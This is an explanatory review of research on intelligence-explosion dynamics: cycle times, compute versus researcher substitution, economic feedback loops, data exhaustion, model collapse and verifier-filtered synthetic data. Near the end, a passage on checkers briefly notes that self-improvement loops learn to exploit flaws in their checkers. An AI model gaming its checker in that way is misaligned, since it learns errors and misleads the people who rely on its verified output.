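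A short calculation gives almost the same number. Suppose a training run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with, while the best available ones improve at a combined rate g. Starting a run of length L one day later shortens it by a fraction 1/L but makes the remaining time more productive by a fraction g, with both measured in days. Waiting therefore gives a better result whenever L exceeds 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4 per year, and 1/g is 8.6 months. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the longest worthwhile run would last about a month, so companies would have a reason to shorten their training runs.

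AI companies could shorten training runs without new chips. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a company can use a doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Cutting a three-month run to one day would take about 6.5 doublings, none of which would make the model more capable.

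Retraining slows acceleration but need not stop it. In Forethought's central case, software has to double in efficiency about five times before research runs twice as fast. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is greater if automation arrives before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought also modelled a case where software efficiency would reach infinity in 5 months without retraining. Retraining lengthened this to 16 months when the first run took 100 days, and to 10 months when it took 30 days. But that model treats retraining as a continuous process with no minimum time. If there were a minimum, efficiency would never reach infinity, by Ord's theorem.

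Nobody knows the minimum time a cycle must take. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run that produces a released model is only the last step of its development. Companies first run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. They can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far this can go.

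Adding researchers cannot fully make up for a slow cycle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop in which each improvement helps research only after a delay τ. Its reproduction number, R, compares the boost to later research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, the effect of an extra improvement grows from cycle to cycle, but it cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ, however much research people add.

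With R = 2 and a delay of six months, this limit is fourfold growth a year. If the effect of an improvement is growing 1.7-fold a year, doing research ten times as fast raises that to 3.2-fold, and doing it a hundred times as fast raises it to 3.9-fold. Halving the delay would raise the limit to 16-fold.

### Ord's four phases

If the generation time has a minimum and ability has a ceiling, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

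- People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at the pace they set.
- AI takes over more of the work and the cycles shorten, so growth is faster than exponential.
- The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
- Ability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

In the worked example, the cycles stop shortening around month 90. Suppose the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, or 30 doublings away, and growth does not slow before reaching it. A would reach the ceiling around month 115 without a minimum cycle time and around month 140 with the 3-month minimum. The minimum prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it delays the billionfold improvement by only about two years.

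The third phase is exponential only if each cycle multiplies A by the same factor. If each cycle adds a fixed amount, A grows linearly. If the return to research stays above 1, the factor increases, and growth remains faster than exponential even with cycles of fixed length.

### What measurements can show

Ord warns that measurements over a finite period cannot establish whether growth is heading for infinity without assuming the form of the equation. The theorem depends on infinitely many future cycles, and any record covers only a finite number. An observer at month 90 of the worked example would have seen 13 cycles, each about 10% shorter than the last, whether or not a 3-month minimum was about to take effect.

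Rising growth rates do not settle the question either. If some measure of ability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. Ord still counts strong returns over some range as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that leading companies could be required to report their generation times, which would show how far cycles had shortened and whether the shortening had stopped.

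Whether growth looks infinite also depends on the measure. A system that fails one task in 100 averages 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails one in 1,000 averages 1,000. If the second system stopped failing altogether, its average would become infinite, but its success rate would rise only from 99.9% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete, behaves somewhat like the average number of tasks per failure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

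Switching to a measure with a maximum, such as a success rate, can remove an infinity, but switching to a logarithmic scale cannot. Even if efficiency became infinite, some abilities might still be limited, for instance where answers are hard to check.

### A constant speed-up

AI research could become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. Ord considers a case where AI makes progress ten times as fast and the speed-up then stays constant. Each year would bring as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade. If ability would have doubled every year without AI, it would instead grow about a thousandfold a year.

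For a tenfold speed-up, a 12-month cycle would have to shrink to about five weeks, including both research and training. If the cycle consists of nine months of research followed by three months of training, even infinitely fast research would make the cycle only four times as fast.

Work outside the loop might not speed up nearly as much. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps people design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

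## Computing power as a limit and as a product

Faster thinking would also do little to speed up some parts of AI research. Researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and every test occupies chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development computing power for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

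If a company has a fixed number of chips, better software can let it run more AI researchers, but its capacity for experiments does not grow with them. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

### Can thought replace experiments?

More thought can save some computing power, because a better researcher discards weak ideas before testing them and designs smaller tests for the rest. But according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), practitioners report that many ideas that work well in small experiments work poorly at larger scale, so researchers have to test promising ideas again with more chips.

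Whitfill and Wu put both inputs into the equation for research progress:

dA/dt = θA^(1−β) F(K, L)^λ

Here θ sets the pace, K is the computing power used for experiments, L is the number of human and AI researchers, and F combines K and L with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is fixed and AI does the research, the condition for growth to accelerate depends on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration on fixed chips |
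|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β, or r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the share of research effort due to experiments |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a maximum no matter how many researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed staff of humans would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

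The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to salaries. The 27 observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Companies bought so much more computing power per employee that σ came out at 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much computing power per researcher when its relative price halves. Thought and computing power would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not stop the software loop.

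Their second version counts experiments instead of computing power, and assumes that a useful experiment must grow along with the largest models. If the price of computing power halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Such experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, yet companies devoted a growing share of spending to them, as they would if they could not do without them. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

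| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That holds for the second column of estimates, but the 0.89 in the first column is below the threshold of 1, while the corresponding main estimate is above it. The 0.89 is close enough to 1 that the true value could be above it, so even the optimistic version depends on how chips are priced.

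The second version has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they set it at a third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The size of the ratio doesn't matter if it was constant, but if it changed, the results could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant. The Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year implies that research used about nine times as much computing power as training. Different definitions may explain part of the gap between the two figures, but the gap shows how poor the public data are.

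Some statistical evidence still supports the second version. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate of σ enormously, which should not have happened if computing power alone were the right measure.

The answer also depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can draw reliable conclusions from tests a thousandth the size of the largest run, they can do a thousand tests with the computing power of that one run. A constant advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for acceleration. But if AI researchers kept finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests, the number of useful experiments could keep growing without more chips.

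Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. An easier method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Until someone does this, modellers have to assume an answer or set the question aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only how well AI thought replaces human thought, and leaves experiments to future research.

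### Algorithms that need large training runs

A shortage of experiments slows the discovery of better algorithms. A fixed supply of chips may also reduce the benefit of those algorithms.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most single improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. This is less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because the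 improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy performance target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that needed more computation. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. A better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more training text multiplies that gain by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could reconstruct. In very small runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

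The 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters. People have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers made the difference between the trends 25% larger or smaller. Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which may depend on scale in other ways.

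If they are right, part of the measured progress in software came from adding chips. For example, take a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that measure their growth is zero. The first measure keeps rising even if nobody invents anything new during the series. Such measures would inflate estimates of r, as Chan and colleagues suspected.

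Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula. Let A be the quality of algorithms, T the computing power used in training and C the resulting capability. The usual assumption is C = A × T. If better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them, the formula might instead be

C = min(A, T) × T

| | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
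| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms become ten times better | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Computing power also rises tenfold | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If T is fixed, capability under the second formula can never exceed T². The first and last rows are the same for both formulas, so we cannot tell which formula is right from a record in which algorithms and computing power grew together, as they largely have in the AI industry.

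Small experiments may also fail to show which algorithms would be valuable at scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A company without enough chips for large tests would reject those methods.

However, companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a company with fixed chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. AI researchers could also shift to looking for such methods.

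Some evidence suggests that such methods exist. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, although it is larger than anything Gundlach and colleagues trained. Large gains are therefore possible at a modest fixed scale. It is unclear whether such gains can turn a modest training run into a frontier model, because matching an old model in less time is a different task from surpassing the best one.

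### Three loops and three explosions

The discussion so far has treated the chips as fixed. But AI can help design better chips, build the factories that make them and the power stations that run them, and earn the money to pay for both. Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by how much of this industry they involve.

In a *software explosion*, the number and design of the chips stay fixed, and AI improves only the software. In a *chip-technology explosion*, AI also does the research of companies such as the chip designer NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the maker of chip-printing machines ASML. Existing factories then print better chips, and nobody needs to build more factories. In a *full-industry explosion*, AI and robots also mine the materials, build the factories and run them, so only natural resources remain fixed.

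The table gives Forethought's estimates for each. Effective computing power means computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

| Type of explosion | Main delay | Chance that growth accelerates | Possible increase in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model: about three months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
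| Full industry | Building factories: years | 90% | 10²³-fold, using energy collected on Earth |

The chances assume that AI has automated all the work involved and that regulation or conflict does not interfere. They rise down the table because each explosion includes the loops above it. For chips, Forethought relies on historical data in which doubling all hardware research led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. It expects extra thought alone to produce fewer doublings, but still more than one.

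The argument for the full industry is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that if the robots also improve their own design, even slightly, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. This could reverse if scarce minerals take more and more work to extract, but Forethought points out that innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages. The percentages are Forethought's judgements, and nobody has yet run a chip industry without people.

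The loops will probably start in the order the table lists them. AI companies can observe their own software work and generate data about it. Chip designers often pass on specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, and testing their ideas requires physical experiments. Running a factory also needs capable robots, which have advanced relatively slowly.

### How weak loops combine

Software and chips can accelerate together even if neither would do so alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for research sectors that help one another. The following example uses made-up numbers for two such sectors.

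| | Effect on the rate of software improvement | Effect on the rate of chip improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software gets 1% better | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| Chips get 1% better | +0.6% | +0.4% |

Software alone has a growth exponent of 0.5 and chips alone have one of 0.4, so each would grow more slowly than exponentially by itself. Suppose software improves by 1% and chips by 0.92%. The rate of software improvement then rises by 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.92 = 1.05%, and the rate of chip improvement rises by 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.97%. Each rate rises about 1.05 times as much as the level of its technology, so both technologies now grow at a higher percentage rate.

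This common multiple is the largest *eigenvalue* of the table, read as a matrix. It takes the place of the growth exponent p when there are several sectors, and growth accelerates if it exceeds 1. For two sectors, it equals half the sum of the diagonal entries and a square root:

[0.5 + 0.4 + √((0.5 − 0.4)² + 4 × 0.6 × 0.6)] / 2 ≈ 1.05

A quicker test is to subtract each sector's own term from 1 and multiply the results, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The product of the cross terms is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is larger, so growth accelerates. If both cross terms were 0.5, their product would be only 0.25 and the eigenvalue would be 0.95. Each sector must also improve the other. If better software improved chips but better chips did nothing for software, the eigenvalue would be 0.5.

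With an eigenvalue of 1.05, growth accelerates very gradually. If software began by doubling every year and the two sectors stayed in step, its growth rate would take about 14 years to double, by which time software would be about a million times better. The condition shows whether growth accelerates, but how soon anyone would notice depends on the size of the eigenvalue and the initial growth rate.

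Revenue adds two more feedback loops to the software loop. In the version Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the three loops have to add up to more than 1. In the second loop, revenue buys computing power and data for training, and in the third, it buys computing power for research. The second loop can run without any improvement in algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the economic loops, but their data allow a rough estimate of the second. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the best models gained about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the natural logarithm of revenue rose by about 0.073 per point. Multiplying training computation by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.073 × 6.5, or 0.48. If each point makes research 9% more productive, the software loop has a strength of about 0.59,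 and the two loops add up to slightly more than 1.

This sum is probably too high. The 9% is an upper estimate, and some of the revenue came from people discovering what existing models could do. The calculation also assumes that companies can buy more and more chips at about the same price. Still, it suggests that the loop through money could be nearly as strong as the one through software, and that leaving it out would understate the chance of acceleration.

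Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. The result held even when some tasks resisted automation, as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. The simulation shows that modest automation in the rest of the economy could determine whether growth becomes infinite, but the six-year figure depends on estimated feedback strengths holding far outside the range of past experience.

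### Chips and money in 2026

The doubling time of the supply of computing power has not shortened so far, as it should if the economic loops were already strong enough to accelerate that supply. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the new computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips.

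Computing power is still growing very fast. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice the power New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to another 2 million H100s. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

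Rising spending explains much of this growth. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested about $380 billion in 2025 and plan to invest about $755 billion in 2026, roughly twice as much, though not all of it is for AI. If a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, the two increases together give roughly the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI measured.

Spending cannot grow like this for long unless the economy speeds up too. If it kept doubling every year, these five companies' spending would match today's private fixed investment in the United States in about three years, and the country's entire current output of about $31 trillion in five to six. Cunningham and colleagues describe this problem as running "out of GDP". Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) argues more generally that exponential growth in inputs soon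 becomes impossible to sustain, but notes that investment showed no signs of slowing at the time.

Suppose AI spending reached its maximum share of the economy and then grew only as fast as the economy, at 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. If chip performance per dollar still improved 1.3-fold a year, new computing power would double every 27 months instead of every nine.

AI could raise this limit by making the whole economy grow faster, but there is little sign of that yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected productivity to rise only 1.4% over the next three years. AI companies can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of existing spending, but that share can't rise indefinitely.

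Builders of economic models also doubt predictions of faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* discusses GATE, a model that predicts 23% economic growth in 2027 under its default settings. Its developers consider that extremely unlikely. They added optional settings for investors' uncertainty, the difficulty of moving workers between jobs, and the tendency of AI developers to invest less when others receive some of the benefit.

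Much of the money for chips comes from investors who expect future profits. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment, not current revenue. The large cloud companies have also borrowed heavily by issuing bonds. Borrowing lets companies buy chips before they have earned the money from AI to pay for them. But if lenders lost confidence, the loop could slow even if the technology kept improving.

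*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, infers the profits that would justify this spending. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to it. In the paper's scenarios, by 2030 AI makes up 8% to 39% of the economy and adds 5 to 58 percentage points to total growth. These figures describe what companies would have to believe for their investments to make sense, so they are not independent evidence that the growth will happen.

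Local opposition is another constraint. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is about a ninth of what the five companies plan to spend in 2026. Companies can build elsewhere, so opposition has so far raised costs and caused delays more than it has reduced the total amount built. It could matter much more if states or national governments adopted similar restrictions.

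### Hammond's objections to explosive growth

Samuel Hammond doubts that the economic loop can produce explosive growth. His essay *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) responds to models by Erdil and Besiroglu and by Tom Davidson, who define explosive growth as the world economy growing 30% a year.

He first objects that the models are extremely sensitive to one exponent. If machines and AI workers can do everything, output depends on the stock of capital, K, raised to the power α. When α is slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually stops, but when it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

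Erdil and Besiroglu answer that research adds to the returns from capital. With a return to research of 0.32, as in the US economy, any α above 0.68 brings the total above 1, so acceleration no longer depends on an exact value. Hammond replies that the 0.32 would itself fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. He compares them to guest workers in Qatar, whose labour earns little because the supply is almost unlimited. Past data cannot rule this out, since research has never had so many workers.

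Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one industry may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza more efficiently, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help make them. This objection is weaker for AI, because the same model can help with many products, but it still applies to know-how that one industry cannot pass on to another.

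The third objection concerns demand. As some goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on those that remain hard to automate. Televisions have become cheaper while health care and child care have become more expensive, at least as a share of household budgets. Overall growth then depends on the slowest-growing essential sectors. If the owners of AI spent all their income on more machines, they would eventually produce far more than anybody wanted to buy, which Hammond compares to China's empty cities.

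A company could still use its own chips to improve its own AI for some time without selling the results to consumers. The demand objection therefore applies more to funding for new chips than to the software loop. Hammond expects an intelligence explosion and a dramatic acceleration of science, but he doubts that either would lead to sustained economic growth of 30% a year.

He expects a temporary surge instead. He cites research by the economist Thomas Philippon, in which US productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages. The size of those yearly steps changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread. On this view, AI would make the steps larger. Growth would speed up for a while before the percentage rate fell again, and a more dramatic surge would end sooner.

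Hammond adds that existing institutions could not survive such a pace. China managed around 10% a year, but it was catching up from a low base. He compares 30% growth in a rich economy to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles per hour in four seconds, whereas a driver could survive going from 0 to 60 in that time.

### Speed and final size

Many of these shortages slow growth without limiting how far it can go. If thought cannot replace experiments, adding researchers soon stops speeding up research on a fixed set of chips, but software can keep improving. Construction delays and a shortage of money postpone new chips without reducing the number that people could eventually make. Algorithms that need large training runs do limit what a given set of chips can achieve, but that limit rises when companies add chips.

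Forethought estimates that chips could become about 10⁶ times better and that industry on Earth could make about 10⁵ times as many. The table shows how long the combined 10¹¹-fold increase would take at different speeds.

| Growth of computing power | Time to reach the same limit |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 27 months | 82 years |
| Doubles every 9 months | 27 years |
| Doubles in 9 months at first, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 7 years |

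In the last row, the final doubling would take about six days, far less than the years it now takes to build a chip factory. Acceleration would therefore probably stop well before the physical limit, and growth would continue at whatever pace construction allowed.

A more distant limit gives growth more time to accelerate, so it can raise the maximum speed. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with the effective computing power used in training doubling roughly every day instead of every three months. But it considers two slower scenarios fairly plausible. In one, progress in software and chip design is too weak to accelerate growth by itself, so growth starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and the full industry gradually speeds it up. In the other, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand, then slows down, and further acceleration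 has to wait for better chips and more factories.

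## Training data: a finite record or something models can make

More chips let a company train larger models, but larger models need more training data. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. The computation in a training run is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a company following this rule with 100 times as much computing power would train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

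Training on a text does not use it up, so human writing is a fixed factor rather than a depletable stock. But a model learns less from each repeated pass over a text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit of more passes falls quickly. If each pass taught 7% less than the one before, four passes would teach 3.6 times as much as the first pass alone and ten would teach 7.4 times as much, but no number of passes would teach more than about 14 times as much.

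### When human text runs short

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the best-known forecast, predicted that developers would be using all high-quality text by 2024. A 2024 revision moved the central estimate to 2028, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 2026 and 2032.

The revision estimates that the web pages in Google's index contain about 510 trillion tokens. Between 10% and 40% of that text is good enough to train on, and training on it repeatedly can have the same effect as having up to five times as much. That gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would match that 300 trillion in just under four years.

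Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives two reasons for the change. Researchers had found that models can learn more from carefully filtered web pages than from books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. They had also found that models can benefit from training on the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

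The estimated stock grew about thirtyfold, but the date moved by only four years because demand grows so fast. Another tenfold increase would add just 2.6 years. People also write new text far too slowly to keep up with demand. Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by at most 10% a year. Chan and colleagues warn that internet text cannot support the current pace of progress past 2028, but they rely on this same forecast, so their warning is not independent evidence for it.

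The date also depends on how companies train their models. Many train a smaller model on more text than the usual rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they train each model with five times the computing power the rule recommends for its size, the text lasts only until 2027.

### Getting more from the same text

Progress need not stop on that date, because a company can keep making its models larger without adding text. Epoch AI estimates that this would be worth up to another 100-fold increase in computing power before the gains level off. If training computation grew fourfold a year, a 100-fold increase would take a little over three years.

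Better methods can also get more out of the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes over the text, larger models, stronger safeguards against memorising, and ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. The combination needed about a fifth as much text as the standard method to reach the same result. The paper tested this on only 200 million tokens, but predicts a similar reduction with larger amounts of text. A single fivefold reduction would postpone the shortage by less than two years, so researchers would have to keep finding new ones.

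Such methods may also run into the limit on time per cycle. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that getting the most out of a repeated text can take a prohibitive number of training steps. These steps have to run one after another, so extra chips cannot fully remove the delay.

### The case that a model cannot feed itself

Models can write text far faster than people can. Chan and colleagues estimate a rate of 10 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI's chips, which could match the whole effective stock in a month. But this text is useful for training only if a model can learn something from it.

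A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to show that it can't. Suppose X is last year's weather in a town, Y is a diary kept there, and Z is a summary by someone who has only the diary. The summary depends on the weather only through the diary. The theorem then states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The summary can't reveal more about the weather than the diary does, however clever its writer is. If X is the world, Y the training text and Z what a model writes after training, the model's writing can't reveal more about the world than its training text did. Many people conclude that training on it is pointless.

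Experience with models that check their own work gives this view some support. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. These systems typically stop improving after a few rounds. One study cited in the paper found that without outside feedback, models could not correct their own reasoning errors and often made their answers worse. Even agents that rewrite their own code depend on benchmarks that people built.

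### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found evidence that training on a model's own output could be harmful. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write an artificial data set of the same size, trained a second model on that, and repeated the process for several generations.

Each generation was worse at predicting real text than a model trained on the original articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history. The ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real text in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

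When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain village, and a perfect model writes 1,000 new documents with the same frequencies. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 37%, and if none does, no later generation can recover it. Even though each mention leads on average to one mention in the next generation, the chance that the village has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases, and the eventual loss of nearly all variety, *model collapse*.

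But their experiments discarded most or all of the real text in each generation, which no company has to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then trained each new generation on stories written by the previous one. The models got worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the researchers kept all the earlier stories, including the originals.

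They also derived the difference mathematically for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model has an error of 1, replacing the data adds another 1 in every generation. If the data accumulate, generation n adds at most 1/n², because the earlier data dilute its new errors. The table also includes a case where each generation trains on a larger data set that contains no real data.

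| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger artificial sets | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The last limit is π²/6, which gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. Keeping the data worked less well for models that generate pictures of faces. Their errors still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

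*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concluded, more pessimistically, that collapse generally persists when real and artificial data are mixed, unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) attributes part of this disagreement to different definitions of "collapse". Some researchers use the word to mean that errors grow without limit, which keeping the data can prevent. Others use it to mean that adding more data no longer brings a model closer to the truth, which can happen even if errors stay small.

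The second problem matters more for self-improvement. In the last column of the table, the models never become useless, but none is better than the first. This result addresses the concern that AI-written text will ruin future models, provided the original data is kept, but it doesn't show how a model could learn something new.

### What a checker adds

In all these experiments, the next model learned from whatever the last one wrote, good or bad. Suppose instead that a model solves a mathematics problem once in 100 tries, and a program can check its answers without error. If the model makes 100 attempts and the program discards the wrong ones, one verified solution remains on average, though there is a 37% chance that none does.

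The model could already produce that solution, but it needed the checker to distinguish it from the 99 failures. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Each verdict here carries about 0.08 bits on average, so 100 verdicts carry about 8. If training on the verified solutions raises the success rate to 2%, the next solution takes about 50 attempts. Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

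Self-play works in a similar way. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned board games such as chess by playing against itself, without any record of human games. The rules determined who had won each game, and its opponent improved as it did. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player.

The method fails on problems that the model never solves, because there is nothing to select. It also needs a very accurate checker when success is rare. The last column of the table assumes a checker that accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones.

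| Model's success rate | Attempts per correct solution | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99% |
| 10% | 10 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% |

A checker that works well on easy problems can thus teach a model mostly errors on hard ones. Rejecting correct solutions does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If the checker rejected half of the correct solutions, the model would need twice as many attempts, but everything it learned would still be right. *Veritas* (2026) studied checkers written by AI and found that their mistakes were mainly rejections of correct solutions. It also points out that all existing self-improvement loops rely on a checker that somebody built beforehand, and that a loop will learn to exploit any flaw in that checker.

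Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. The digits degenerated without a checker, but when a checker filtered out bad pictures, they became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real examples.

But their mathematical analysis, again for linear regression, shows that the model eventually converges to the checker's knowledge. If the checker is biased, early gains level off and may reverse. A human teacher or a stronger model used as the checker therefore sets a ceiling near its own knowledge. The rules of chess or logic set a much higher ceiling, because they determine who won a game or whether a proof is valid even when nobody has seen that game or proof before.

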